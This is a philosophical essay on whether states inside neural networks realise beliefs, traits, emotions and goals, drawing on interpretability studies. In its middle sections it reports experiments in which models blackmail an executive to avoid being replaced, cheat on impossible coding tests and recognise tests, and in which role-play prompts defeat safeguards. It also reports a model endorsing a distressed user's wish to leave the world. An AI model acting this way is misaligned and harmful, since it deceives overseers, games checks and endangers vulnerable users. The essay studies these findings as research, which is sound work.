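A perfect score isn't always the right aim. Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly except when the first two are 1 and 2, in which case its hidden activations are those that normally go with a sum of 4. It therefore answers 7 to (1, 2, 3). We would like to say that the network misrepresents the sum of 1 and 2, but an algorithm with the same mistake built in would fit the network better, and relative to that algorithm the network makes no error. Geiger and colleagues discuss a case like this and suggest that the simpler algorithm, which adds correctly, might explain more even though it fits slightly less well.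 This matters because many philosophers think that a state can represent something only if it could also misrepresent it.

### What a belief would have to do

Addition comes with an obvious algorithm, but belief doesn't, so somebody has to say what its role involves. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

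1. Accuracy: on plain facts that we would expect the model to know, the state should usually be right.
2. Coherence: the state should respect logic and survive rephrasing. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
3. Uniformity: the same way of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and people.
4. Use: the model should rely on the state in deciding what to output.

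A probe's accuracy is not enough to show that the internal state it detects plays the causal role. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true, and the probes did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". Their data contained no negated sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann added some, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance. Accuracy fell even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences.

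Coherence alone is too weak in another way. We can test for it without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state shouldn't mark both "even" and "odd" as true. Burns and colleagues built a probing method mainly on this idea, but it also proved fragile. Herrmann and Levinstein think this is because other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners, are about as coherent as truth.

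Later results are more encouraging. Friedman and Duede report that Bürger and colleagues found two directions related to truth in language models. One works for both affirmative and negated sentences, while the other is sensitive to which kind a sentence is. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could easily pick up a mixture of the two, which would explain the earlier failure. The evidence on use is less clear. Probes can test the first three criteria, but testing use requires changing the state and seeing what happens to the output.

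The criteria are sensible for finding beliefs but less convincing as conditions for having them. Herrmann and Levinstein want a state that is useful to people studying the model, so they exclude one that plays the role of belief but that nobody can interpret. Whether a state realises belief shouldn't depend on whether anyone can interpret it. Uniformity raises a similar doubt. A model that stored beliefs about cities in one way and beliefs about numbers in another, but used both in the same way, would fail this criterion. Yet it would resemble the case Horgan imagined, in which one mind realises the same kind of state in different ways.

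### Belief or acceptance?

Suppose a chatbot is told to assume that the user is a doctor. A state inside the model might mark "the user is a doctor" as true, fit with the model's other states and shape its answers on every subject. The model may still not believe it. Perhaps it only accepts this, as a defence lawyer accepts her client's innocence for the purposes of a trial.

Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance. Philosophers hold that belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with the practical stakes. To tell which a model has, we would therefore have to vary both the evidence and the stakes. Suppose a model treats the user as a doctor. If it continued to do so despite evidence that the user was lying, but stopped once the request concerned a lethal dose, acceptance would be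 the better description.

They draw a parallel with research on weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by producing electric fields. When two fish meet, they adjust their signals to avoid interfering with each other. Scientists had mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. When the scientists later watched fish catch prey, they realised that such signals were mainly communication between fish, and that prey produced much narrower ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

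This seems a fair criticism of relying on probes. It counts less against interchange interventions, because their results are themselves behaviour and researchers could repeat them at different stakes. Friedman and Duede go further and propose studying how models behave across many kinds of conversation, mostly setting aside whether the models have mental states in the traditional sense. That may be the best way to decide where to trust a model, but it can't settle what realises a disposition, because Block's lookup machine could behave in all the same ways.

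### Putnam's rock

All of these tests require us to tell a network that follows an algorithm from one that doesn't. In 1988 Putnam, by then a critic of the functionalism he had helped to found, argued that this distinction is much less secure than it looks.

Consider an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. A rock warming in the sun for four minutes passes through four different physical states, p1 to p4. If we define A as "p1 or p3" and B as "p2 or p4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does. We could do the same for any other sequence of states. So if implementing an automaton requires only some mapping from physical states to its states, the rock implements every automaton of this kind. Functionalism would then become trivial if having a mind were just a matter of implementing such an automaton.

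Chalmers replied that the mapping covers only what actually happened to the rock, whereas an automaton's rules also specify what would follow from states it isn't in. He also required the automaton's state to have several components, each corresponding to its own part of the physical system, and required those parts to affect one another as the automaton's rules specify.

Interchange interventions test this sort of counterfactual. In an ordinary run on (1, 2, 3), S never equals 9, so the predicted output of 12 would occur only if we intervened. A mapping made up to fit the rock's history yields no such predictions.

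### When the mapping does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that counterfactuals don't remove the problem if we can translate the activations however we like. They proved that, with this freedom, almost any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly with any algorithm for that task. Their other main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information in the input, that every layer has activations that produce each possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.

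The sum example shows roughly how this works. Suppose a hidden layer preserves a, b and c, and we want to claim that the network first computes T = b + c, although it doesn't. We relabel each hidden state as a pair: T and everything else. Taking T from the source and the rest from the base may give a new pair that no ordinary input produces. We can choose which hidden state this pair stands for, so we pick one that makes the later layers give the right answer. The swap then succeeds because we used the right answers to build the mapping.

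This problem does not arise for the two-unit network above. Its hidden activations are the same for (1, 2, 3), where T is 5, and (2, 1, 3), where T is 4, so no mapping can recover T from them. The activations of large language models usually preserve the input, so a mapping can rarely be ruled out this way.

The experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear mapping, IIA reached 100% in untrained models with random weights. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the mapping still fitted them after training, though less well. On the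 task with four shapes, IIA was over 80% in untrained networks, where guessing would give about 50%.

An untrained model has no real method for picking out Juana, so the mapping must have learned to do it. In a further experiment, the mapping failed when the test sentences contained names it had not been trained on, which supports this explanation.

In Sutter and colleagues' main experiments, multi-layered reversible networks could learn the mappings that the theorem guarantees for every algorithm except one, which copied the first input into an intermediate variable. Sutter and colleagues suspected that their mapping was too small for that algorithm. Geiger and colleagues' claim that even these networks could not learn the mappings is therefore too broad.

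### Which mappings should count?

For implementation, Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept any translation between algorithm and network, however elaborate, because it guarantees control. If we make the translated change to the network, the output will be what the algorithm predicts. They ask for restrictions on the translation only when we want a claim of implementation to explain behaviour or predict it in new situations.

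Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit for the task with four shapes. One part of the circuit compares the first pair, and another works out the final answer directly from all four shapes. The output copies the second part, and nothing uses the first. Yet a translation turns this circuit into the algorithm with two separate comparisons, because the second pair matches exactly when the two parts have the same value. To make the circuit behave as if the first comparison had come out differently, we have to rewire the second part so that it no longer depends on the first pair, rather than just change a value. Geiger and colleagues count the circuit as implementing the algorithm, while granting that many people will feel it doesn't.

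Their standard seems too weak for realisation. If an untrained Pythia realises the algorithm for picking out names, then realising that algorithm can't explain why a trained model succeeds where the untrained one fails. Loose compositional accounts of realisation were uninformative in the same way.

But if we restrict mappings only because restrictions help us to predict, realisation may again seem to depend on our purposes. A better restriction would require the network's later layers to pick out the state in much the same way as the mapping does. This gives some reason to prefer linear mappings in a language model. Attention heads and other components begin by taking weighted sums of the activations, so they can read a direction in one step but would need several to undo an elaborate code.

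There is some evidence in favour of linear mappings. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of a linear mapping rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, while that of a flexible mapping was near 100% from the start. But the linear mapping's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that the mapping had learned part of the task itself. Researchers should therefore test the same kind of mapping on an untrained copy of the network. If it scores high there too, a high score on the trained network is poor evidence that the internal state plays the causal role.

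The mapping should also work on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used only linear mappings to locate causal variables inside models and found that this helped predict how the models would behave on altered versions of a task. For example, we might take a model that can tell whether a price in Canadian dollars lies between two others and ask it the same question in Turkish lira. If the same state still carries the comparison, we have reason to expect the right answer, which we would not have from a mapping that merely memorised the dollar questions.

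Requiring linearity could still rule out some realisers. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. The networks encoded each symbol's identity as a vector's direction and its position in the list as the vector's size, so the vectors for one symbol at different positions could lie along the same line. A purely linear search would miss this arrangement, although the networks used it. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but a failed linear search shows only that no linear state plays the causal role.

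## Experiments on internal states behind traits and goals

Most researchers who study the traits of language models look for directions, so they may miss states that aren't linear. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues started from descriptions of traits, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, and extracted a direction for each. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), researchers could use these directions to monitor and steer a model's traits. The directions also revealed changes in behaviour after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. This training often pushed models along the directions in unexpected ways.

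A disposition might be realised in a network's weights or in its activations. The finding about fine-tuning links the two, since fine-tuning changes the weights and a direction describes activations. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model more sycophantic and shifts its activations further along the sycophancy direction on a wide range of prompts. The weights would then realise the lasting tendency by making a momentary state more common. The direction would help explain how the tendency works without being the tendency itself.

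### The Assistant among 275 roles

Developers train a chatbot to present one default character, usually called the Assistant. Lu and colleagues looked for this character in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. They discarded answers in which the model had not taken on the role. For each role, they then averaged the activations separately over two kinds of answer, those in which the model fully became the character and those in which it showed some of the character's traits but still called itself an AI. This gave up to two vectors per role.

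The roles varied most along nearly the same line in all three models, with evaluators and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The default Assistant lay close to the consultants' extreme. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as

v = (average activation as the Assistant) − (average of the vectors for fully adopted roles)

so that a larger value of h · v means a more Assistant-like state.

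Steering along the axis changed how the models behaved. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that it was a language model developed in China. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. They also tried prompts that tell a model to play somebody who would help with harmful requests, which succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Steering towards the Assistant made these prompts much less effective.

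However, distance from the Assistant doesn't realise a disposition to do harm. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, and then made a harmful request. Qwen's position on the axis during the first answer was only moderately correlated with how often it helped with the harmful request. It was about equally far from the Assistant when playing an angel as when playing a demon, but it helped more often as a demon. On Shoemaker's account, a realiser must bring all the powers of the property it realises. Distance from the Assistant doesn't meet this condition, because Qwen can be as far away in the angel role as in the demon role without being as disposed to help with harmful requests. Positions near the Assistant end of the axis seem to inhibit harm, while elsewhere whether Qwen helps seems to depend on the role.

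Lu and colleagues also used the direction to steer versions of Gemma and Llama that had not yet been trained as chatbots. When the steered models completed the sentence "My job is to", they described helping professions more often and religious callings less often. So the direction seems to have represented helpful people before it represented the Assistant. Its effect depends on the rest of the network, as functionalists would expect.

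### Fifteen turns of conversation

Lu and colleagues tested how stable the default character is by having other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but drifted away when the user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own awareness. In one conversation, Llama eventually endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

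Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous answer. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and not on the previous position. This doesn't quite follow. In a conversation about grief, most messages are about grief, so the latest one would predict the position even if the whole conversation determined it.

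A better test is to change the subject. Lu and colleagues describe a conversation in which the user told Qwen to be a broker of inside information, and Qwen answered a series of unethical questions. The user then asked for ordinary explanations and advice, and Qwen's position returned to the Assistant's usual range. When the user next asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs. Recent messages evidently made a large difference, but earlier ones may still have had some influence. We can't tell from a single conversation how common this pattern is.

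They also tried to prevent drift by limiting how far the activations could move, which they call activation capping. If v has length 1, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

where τ is the lowest position allowed. For example, if τ is 5 and h · v is 3, the rule adds 2v and brings the position up to 5. If h · v is 7, nothing changes. With τ set at roughly the Assistant's average and the rule applied at several layers, harmful answers to the role-playing prompts fell by nearly 60%, and scores on four tests of ability did not suffer. The researchers picked the best of many settings by its results on such tests, so the figure is probably a little optimistic. Even so, about 40% of the harmful answers remained, so the model's position on this axis can't be the whole causal basis of its compliance.

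Llama seems to have been disposed all along to be the Assistant in some conversations and to drift in others, rather than to have lost its disposition to be the Assistant when it drifted. Its weights were the same at the fifteenth turn as at the first, and a coding question in a new conversation would have brought the Assistant back. The weights realise all of these tendencies, and the position on the axis is a momentary state through which some of them work. This is close to Gillett's view that properties of the parts together give the whole its powers. Lu and colleagues allow that the weights may encode aspects of the Assistant that never show up explicitly in the activations, and that a straight line probably doesn't capture the character fully.

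### Desperation in a language model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. They chose 171 emotion words and had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt the emotion but the text could not name it. For each emotion, the researchers averaged Claude's activations over the stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. Unrelated features of the text sometimes affected the resulting vectors, so the researchers also removed from them the main directions along which activations varied in neutral dialogues.

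The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, though the user sounded just as cheerful.

To test whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude processed an activity's description raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector had a correlation of 0.85 with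 how well the vector's activation had predicted Claude's preferences beforehand.

This shows that the vectors influence choices, but not that they make Claude want things. Adding the "hostile" vector to the words "format data into tables" may change what activity the words seem to describe. Claude might then avoid the activity because it seems hostile, just as a person can turn down an invitation that sounds hostile without feeling hostile themselves.

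To test for blackmail, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude play an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. They used an earlier version of the model because the released one recognised too often that it was in a test. They also gave Claude programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one task, Claude had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast, but could cheat with a shortcut that works only for regular sequences. The table shows the results of adding or subtracting a vector about 5% as long as a typical activation.

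| | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% | 100% |

In one transcript, the "desperate" vector became more active as Claude's attempts at the list task kept failing. Adding the vector led to cheating on programming tests and to blackmail in an unrelated office scenario. We would expect desperation in a person to have similar causes and effects. These results are therefore better evidence of a state that fills a role than finding a direction that affected only one behaviour would be. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail rarer, so the effect did not depend simply on whether the feeling was good or bad. When Claude cheated with "desperate" added, its written reasoning showed no clear sign of emotion, so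 nobody could have found the cause by reading the transcript.

Common-sense psychology can accommodate almost any result, which weakens this evidence. Subtracting the "nervous" vector made blackmail more frequent, which we can naturally explain by saying that nerves hold people back. If it had made blackmail rarer, we could have said that nervous people lash out. To test whether a vector plays the role of an emotion, researchers would need to specify that role before seeing the results.

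Adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector also made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting it made Claude harsher. When a user claimed to paint events before they happened, Claude politely suggested ways to test this without steering, but called the paintings a profound gift with "loving" added. Part of the causal basis of sycophancy in this model therefore seems to help produce warmth too. On Shoemaker's account, it can still help to realise sycophancy.

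### Whose desperation is it?

In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector was active when Claude planned its threat, but also when it processed an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other party's, but none reserved for the Assistant. An active "desperate" vector therefore shows only that Claude is representing somebody's desperation.

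The researchers steered throughout the scenario, so they may have made the executive seem more desperate too, and therefore easier to threaten. But the Assistant wrote about its own survival in the steered transcripts, which suggests that this isn't the main explanation. The concept of desperation seems to have shaped the behaviour of the character Claude was presenting here, though that doesn't show whether the character has a mind.

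Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state, one that would persist while a character talked about something else. They trained a probe on several kinds of dialogue to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker had. It was right between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training examples. The researchers suggest that any lasting state is either non-linear or implicit in what the attention heads can retrieve from earlier tokens. An apparently stable mood might then be a series of similar states with gaps between them, and the same might be true of an occurrent goal.

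Some evidence suggests how a model's weights could realise a lasting temperament without a permanently active mood. Just before it answered, Claude's activations were more "brooding" and "gloomy" and less "playful" and "exuberant" after chatbot training than before it. The changes were much the same for neutral and distressing prompts, so training had apparently altered which momentary states a wide range of prompts would produce.

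Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that it behaves in ways modelled on emotional humans and that representations of emotion concepts help to produce this behaviour. Functionalists about the mind would also require a state with most of the emotion's causes and effects. The "desperate" vector has a few of these causes and effects, so it could be part of a realiser on Lewis's account.

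### What emotions do to the rest of the mind

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) identify what they think is missing. They think emotions serve both to interpret situations in a way that is sensitive to context and to reorganise how the mind works in response. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to flee. Goldenberg and Gross don't think emotion requires a body or conscious feeling. They think a group of people can have a collective fear, spread across its members, if the group's attention narrows and its decisions speed up.

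They call the evidence on both functions mixed. On interpretation, they grant that Claude responds flexibly to emotional significance. But they argue that human emotions have no consistent neural signature, so a single stable vector for fear looks more like the concept of fear than fear itself.

That argument isn't very persuasive. If human fear has many realisers, it doesn't follow that every system capable of fear does. Sofroniew and colleagues also obtained each vector by averaging over 1,200 stories, a method that would produce one vector per emotion however much the individual cases differed. Finding a single vector for an emotion is therefore little evidence about whether Claude's internal states vary.

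Goldenberg and Gross have a stronger case on the second function, because the study mostly measured what Claude wrote and chose, not whether emotion vectors changed how it processed information. But they also say that no reorganisation takes place, because each run of the network has a fixed computational structure. The weights are fixed, but the attention heads draw on different earlier tokens depending on the activations. Adding the "afraid" vector could therefore make Claude draw more heavily on the threatening parts of a prompt, or reason more briefly before deciding, and researchers could measure both effects.

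One existing result may be an example of this. When researchers strongly added the "angry" vector, Claude often stopped scheming and told the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage. This looks like a change in planning as well as in tone. But the researchers added the vector continually, so the result can't show that Claude would have sustained such a state by itself.

### Push and release

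*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) accepts that the emotion vectors have causal effects but doubts that they amount to stable dispositions. It applies Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for belief to them. Use has the strongest support, coherence has some, and nobody has yet established uniformity across subjects. Accuracy has no direct counterpart, because an emotion isn't true or false. The closest equivalent is whether the emotion is appropriate, which we can't determine from activations alone.

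Zare also argues that a sample of outputs doesn't identify the disposition that produced them. A model might decline a harmful request because it represents the harm, because it recognises a test, or because declining has earned rewards. As with sycophancy, enough trials can measure a model's tendency to decline under specified conditions, but they can't show why it declines or what it would do under untested conditions. Zare wants to know both because she is interested in whether good behaviour would survive a change of incentives.

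A researcher could try to settle the matter by pushing a model's activations away from their normal state and seeing whether they return. Zare objects that a single push and return shows nothing, because any system drifts back once the pushing stops. That is too strong as a general claim, since a door that somebody pushes open may stay open, but it is nearly right for language models. The activations at each new token depend on the weights and the preceding text. When a researcher stops adding a vector, its only remaining traces are the words written during the steering and any intermediate results the program has stored for them. If the program recomputes those results from the text, only the words remain. Most of the return to normal therefore comes from how the network is built, whatever its dispositions are.

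She proposes a more demanding test:

1. Sustain the push over many steps, then release it.
2. Measure recovery in new contexts that don't repeat the original instructions or hints of reward.
3. Do the same to a second model that behaved identically before the push but came by its behaviour differently, for example by following a prompt instead of through training.

If both models recover equally well, the test hasn't distinguished them. If only one recovers, that is evidence that its disposition is more stable, though not necessarily good, because vices can be stable too.

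Lu and colleagues took Qwen's return to its default character after the insider-trading prompt as a sign of an "Assistant attractor", a state to which the model tends to return. By Zare's standard, this return is poor evidence of an attractor, because it followed ordinary practical questions from the user, and such questions produce the Assistant character anyway.

Zare uses "character" in the moral sense, to mean a stable and integrated set of emotional dispositions. She thinks it requires three things that current language models generally lack: conditions that matter to the system's own continued operation, a history that changes its later responses, and a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values. She suggests testing the first by comparing how an agent plans when its budget can actually run out with how another plans when it is only told about a budget. Sofroniew and colleagues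 report a coding session in which the "desperate" vector became active as Claude noted how many tokens it had used. Without Zare's comparison, we can't tell whether the vector responded to the actual limit or only to the words about it. If the two agents behaved alike, the vector's activity would look more like a response to a described predicament than a sign that anything was at stake for the system.

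### Where the cheese is

Emotions and traits can affect behaviour without being directed at a particular outcome. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find goals inside a network. It studied a much simpler system, which an earlier team had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

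Three measures of distance, including how far the cheese was from the point where the two routes divided, correctly predicted which route the network took in 82.4% of mazes. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network had more than one goal and that the context determined which it pursued.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. In 11 of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. In a kind of interchange intervention, Mini and colleagues replaced the values in these 11 channels with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the dividing point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affected behaviour mainly, but not only, by carrying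 the position of the cheese.

They could also redirect the network by raising one of the 32,768 activations at that layer, after which it often headed for the corresponding part of the maze. They measured success by the typical probability of each correct step along the direct route, which averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Over a ten-step route, these probabilities multiply to a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance of going straight to the target without a wrong move or a pause. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

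Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal. The channels do represent the network's target, but it isn't clear that they make the network pursue it. A thirsty man who hears that the pub has moved will walk in a different direction, but he still wants a drink. Similarly, editing a channel may give the network wrong information about where the cheese is without changing how it uses that information.

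Several of the results fit this reading. When the channels marked a distant position, the network often ignored it, just as it ignored distant cheese. The researchers computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for an empty maze from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, and often had the same effect as removing the cheese from view. Adding it made no difference. We would expect adding it to have some effect if it represented how strongly the network was drawn to cheese, but not if it only represented that cheese was present, because the network would already represent that.

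To find the state that makes the network pursue cheese, researchers would need to change how the network responds to the marked position without changing the position itself. For example, an edit might make it avoid cheese in every maze. The state changed by such an edit would be closer to a desire, while the 11 channels are closer to a belief about where the cheese is. Going to the cheese seems to depend on both, and on whatever compares the distances. This again fits Gillett's account, since no single part has the power to seek cheese.

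### Planning to push boxes

A goal should also help to select the means of achieving it, but the maze experiments don't show whether the network planned its route. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an agent planned when playing the puzzle game Sokoban. The player must push boxes on to target squares and can't pull them back, so a careless move may make a puzzle impossible. The agent learned from rewards and was "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of the game for trying out moves in advance.

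The researchers first used probes to look for concepts that a planner would need. They then examined how plans formed in the agent's activations. Finally, they changed those plans and found that the agent's behaviour changed too. The plans included predictions of the long-term effects of the agent's actions and influenced which actions it chose. They emerged in training at the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation before acting, as we would expect if it used that time to plan. The agent's planning method strongly resembled a search that follows many paths at once, working forwards from the current position and backwards from the target.

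This comes closer than the cheese channels to what representationalists and functionalists require of a goal. The internal state specifies the steps that would reach a target, and the interventions show that the agent used this information. The agent also differs from Block's lookup machine, which could make the same moves without representing where they led.

An agent can also work out a plan without having the goal that the plan would achieve. A chess player can work out her opponent's best attack without wanting it to succeed, and an agent that wanted to keep the boxes off their targets could use the same search as one that wanted to put them there. These possibilities are hard to separate in ordinary Sokoban because the aim never changes. An experiment could separate them by training an agent on several aims with the same boxes and squares, then swapping the state thought to carry the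 aim. If the agent formed new plans to suit the new aim, even in unfamiliar layouts, that would be much stronger evidence that the state realises its goal.

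## Same behaviour from different internal workings

Suppose researchers found the state that makes the Sokoban agent push boxes onto their targets. Another agent, trained from different starting weights, might learn to play equally well without that state. To find out whether this happens, researchers need networks that behave alike and that they understand well enough to compare. The best-known example involves arithmetic rather than goals.

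### Clocks and pizzas

In modular addition, the count starts again after a fixed number, as it does on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers this way, with the count restarting after 59 instead of 12. Some networks used a method that Nanda and colleagues had already discovered, which Zhong and colleagues called the clock. Others used a new method, the pizza.

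Both methods start by giving each number t a point on a circle, with coordinates (cos wt, sin wt). On an ordinary clock w is 30°, which puts 10 at 300° and 3 at 90°. To add a and b, a clock network then does the following:

1. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points to find the point at the sum of their angles. This relies on school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
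2. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is right.

For 10 + 3 the angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. A pizza network never multiplies the coordinates:

1. It averages the two points, which gives the midpoint between them.
2. It doubles the midpoint's angle and keeps its distance from the centre.
3. It gives each possible answer a score of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

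The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at 15°, and doubling this gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. The midpoint of 6 and 7 lies at 195°, and doubling that gives 390°, which is the same position as 30°. All pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the region around that line looks like two opposite slices of pizza.

The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so the score of the right answer varies from sum to sum:

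| Sum | Midpoint's angle | Right answer's score, clock | Right answer's score, pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 195° | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 = 1 | 15° | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 15° | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 11 + 5 = 4 | none | 1 | 0 |

On a 12-hour dial, 10 is opposite 4 and 11 is opposite 5. The midpoint of each pair is the centre, so the pizza method can't distinguish the two sums. On a dial with 59 positions no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. The networks compensate by using several circles with different values of w, so that numbers far apart on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to one circle, it got only 32.8% of sums right, down from 91.4% with three circles. A clock network with three circles got every sum right.

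The scores also showed which method a network was using. With a single circle left, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

This seems to be a case of multiple realisation, even by Polger and Shapiro's strict conditions. The networks share an ability but use different operations to achieve it, much as corkscrews differ in their levers. The difference also looks like more than individual variation, because Zhong and colleagues found sharp transitions between the methods as they varied the networks' width and the strength of their attention. The networks share a disposition if we define it by which answer scores highest. If we define it by the probabilities of answers, a critic could fairly object that the behaviour isn't quite the same, since softmax will turn the pizza network's weaker scores into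 less confident answers.

### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of the same abstract algorithm. They call it the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after an old result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 has a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows the candidates to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second narrows them to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, because no other number below 91 is on both lists.

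According to McCracken and colleagues, networks do something similar but less exact. Each hidden unit responds in a wave pattern and becomes active for answers that lie near one another on its own circle. Units with other circles become active for other sets of answers, and the right answer gets the most support overall. They found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention. They compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that run the same search procedure but store their data differently.

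The proposed algorithm is specific enough that a network could succeed at the task without fitting it. It predicts that the number of circles grows only with the logarithm of the dial's size, and networks trained on dials of very different sizes matched this prediction.

Whether there are two realisers here or one depends on how finely we describe them. If we list the weights, even two clock networks differ. If we describe the operations, there are two methods, and if we describe how the network combines evidence about the answer, there may be only one. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* makes the same point about ordinary objects. Many materials will do for a corkscrew, but far fewer for a moulded plastic corkscrew of a particular shape.

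We can also describe the pizza algorithm in finer detail. Zhong and colleagues checked, by trying every input, that the network doubled the angle, but they didn't explain how it did so. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) tried to explain that step, which might itself be realised in more than one way.

This doesn't make the count arbitrary, because each level of description supports different predictions. We can predict from the shared algorithm how many circles a network needs, but we need the distinction between clock and pizza to predict whether a network reduced to one circle will fail on nearly opposite numbers. McCracken and colleagues have therefore not refuted multiple realisation. If anything, they have better described what the two realisers have in common. The same choice of level arises for sycophancy. Every sycophantic model might represent the user's opinion and favour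 matching answers, even if no two models used similar attention heads to do it.

### Do models converge?

Clock and pizza networks both place numbers on circles but use this representation differently. So when researchers report that different models have similar representations, the models may still use them in different ways.

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models become more alike as they grow, even when one handles images and another text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis because the models might all be approaching one statistical picture of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that researchers haven't agreed on what the models are converging to.

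To compare two models with different numbers of units, researchers give both the same inputs and check whether the resulting activations are related in the same way within each model. They can't compare the activations entry by entry because the vectors have different lengths. For example, they can check whether a picture of a fox is closer to a picture of a dog than to one of a bus in both models. Some measures compare the whole pattern of similarities, while others compare only which few inputs are nearest to each input.

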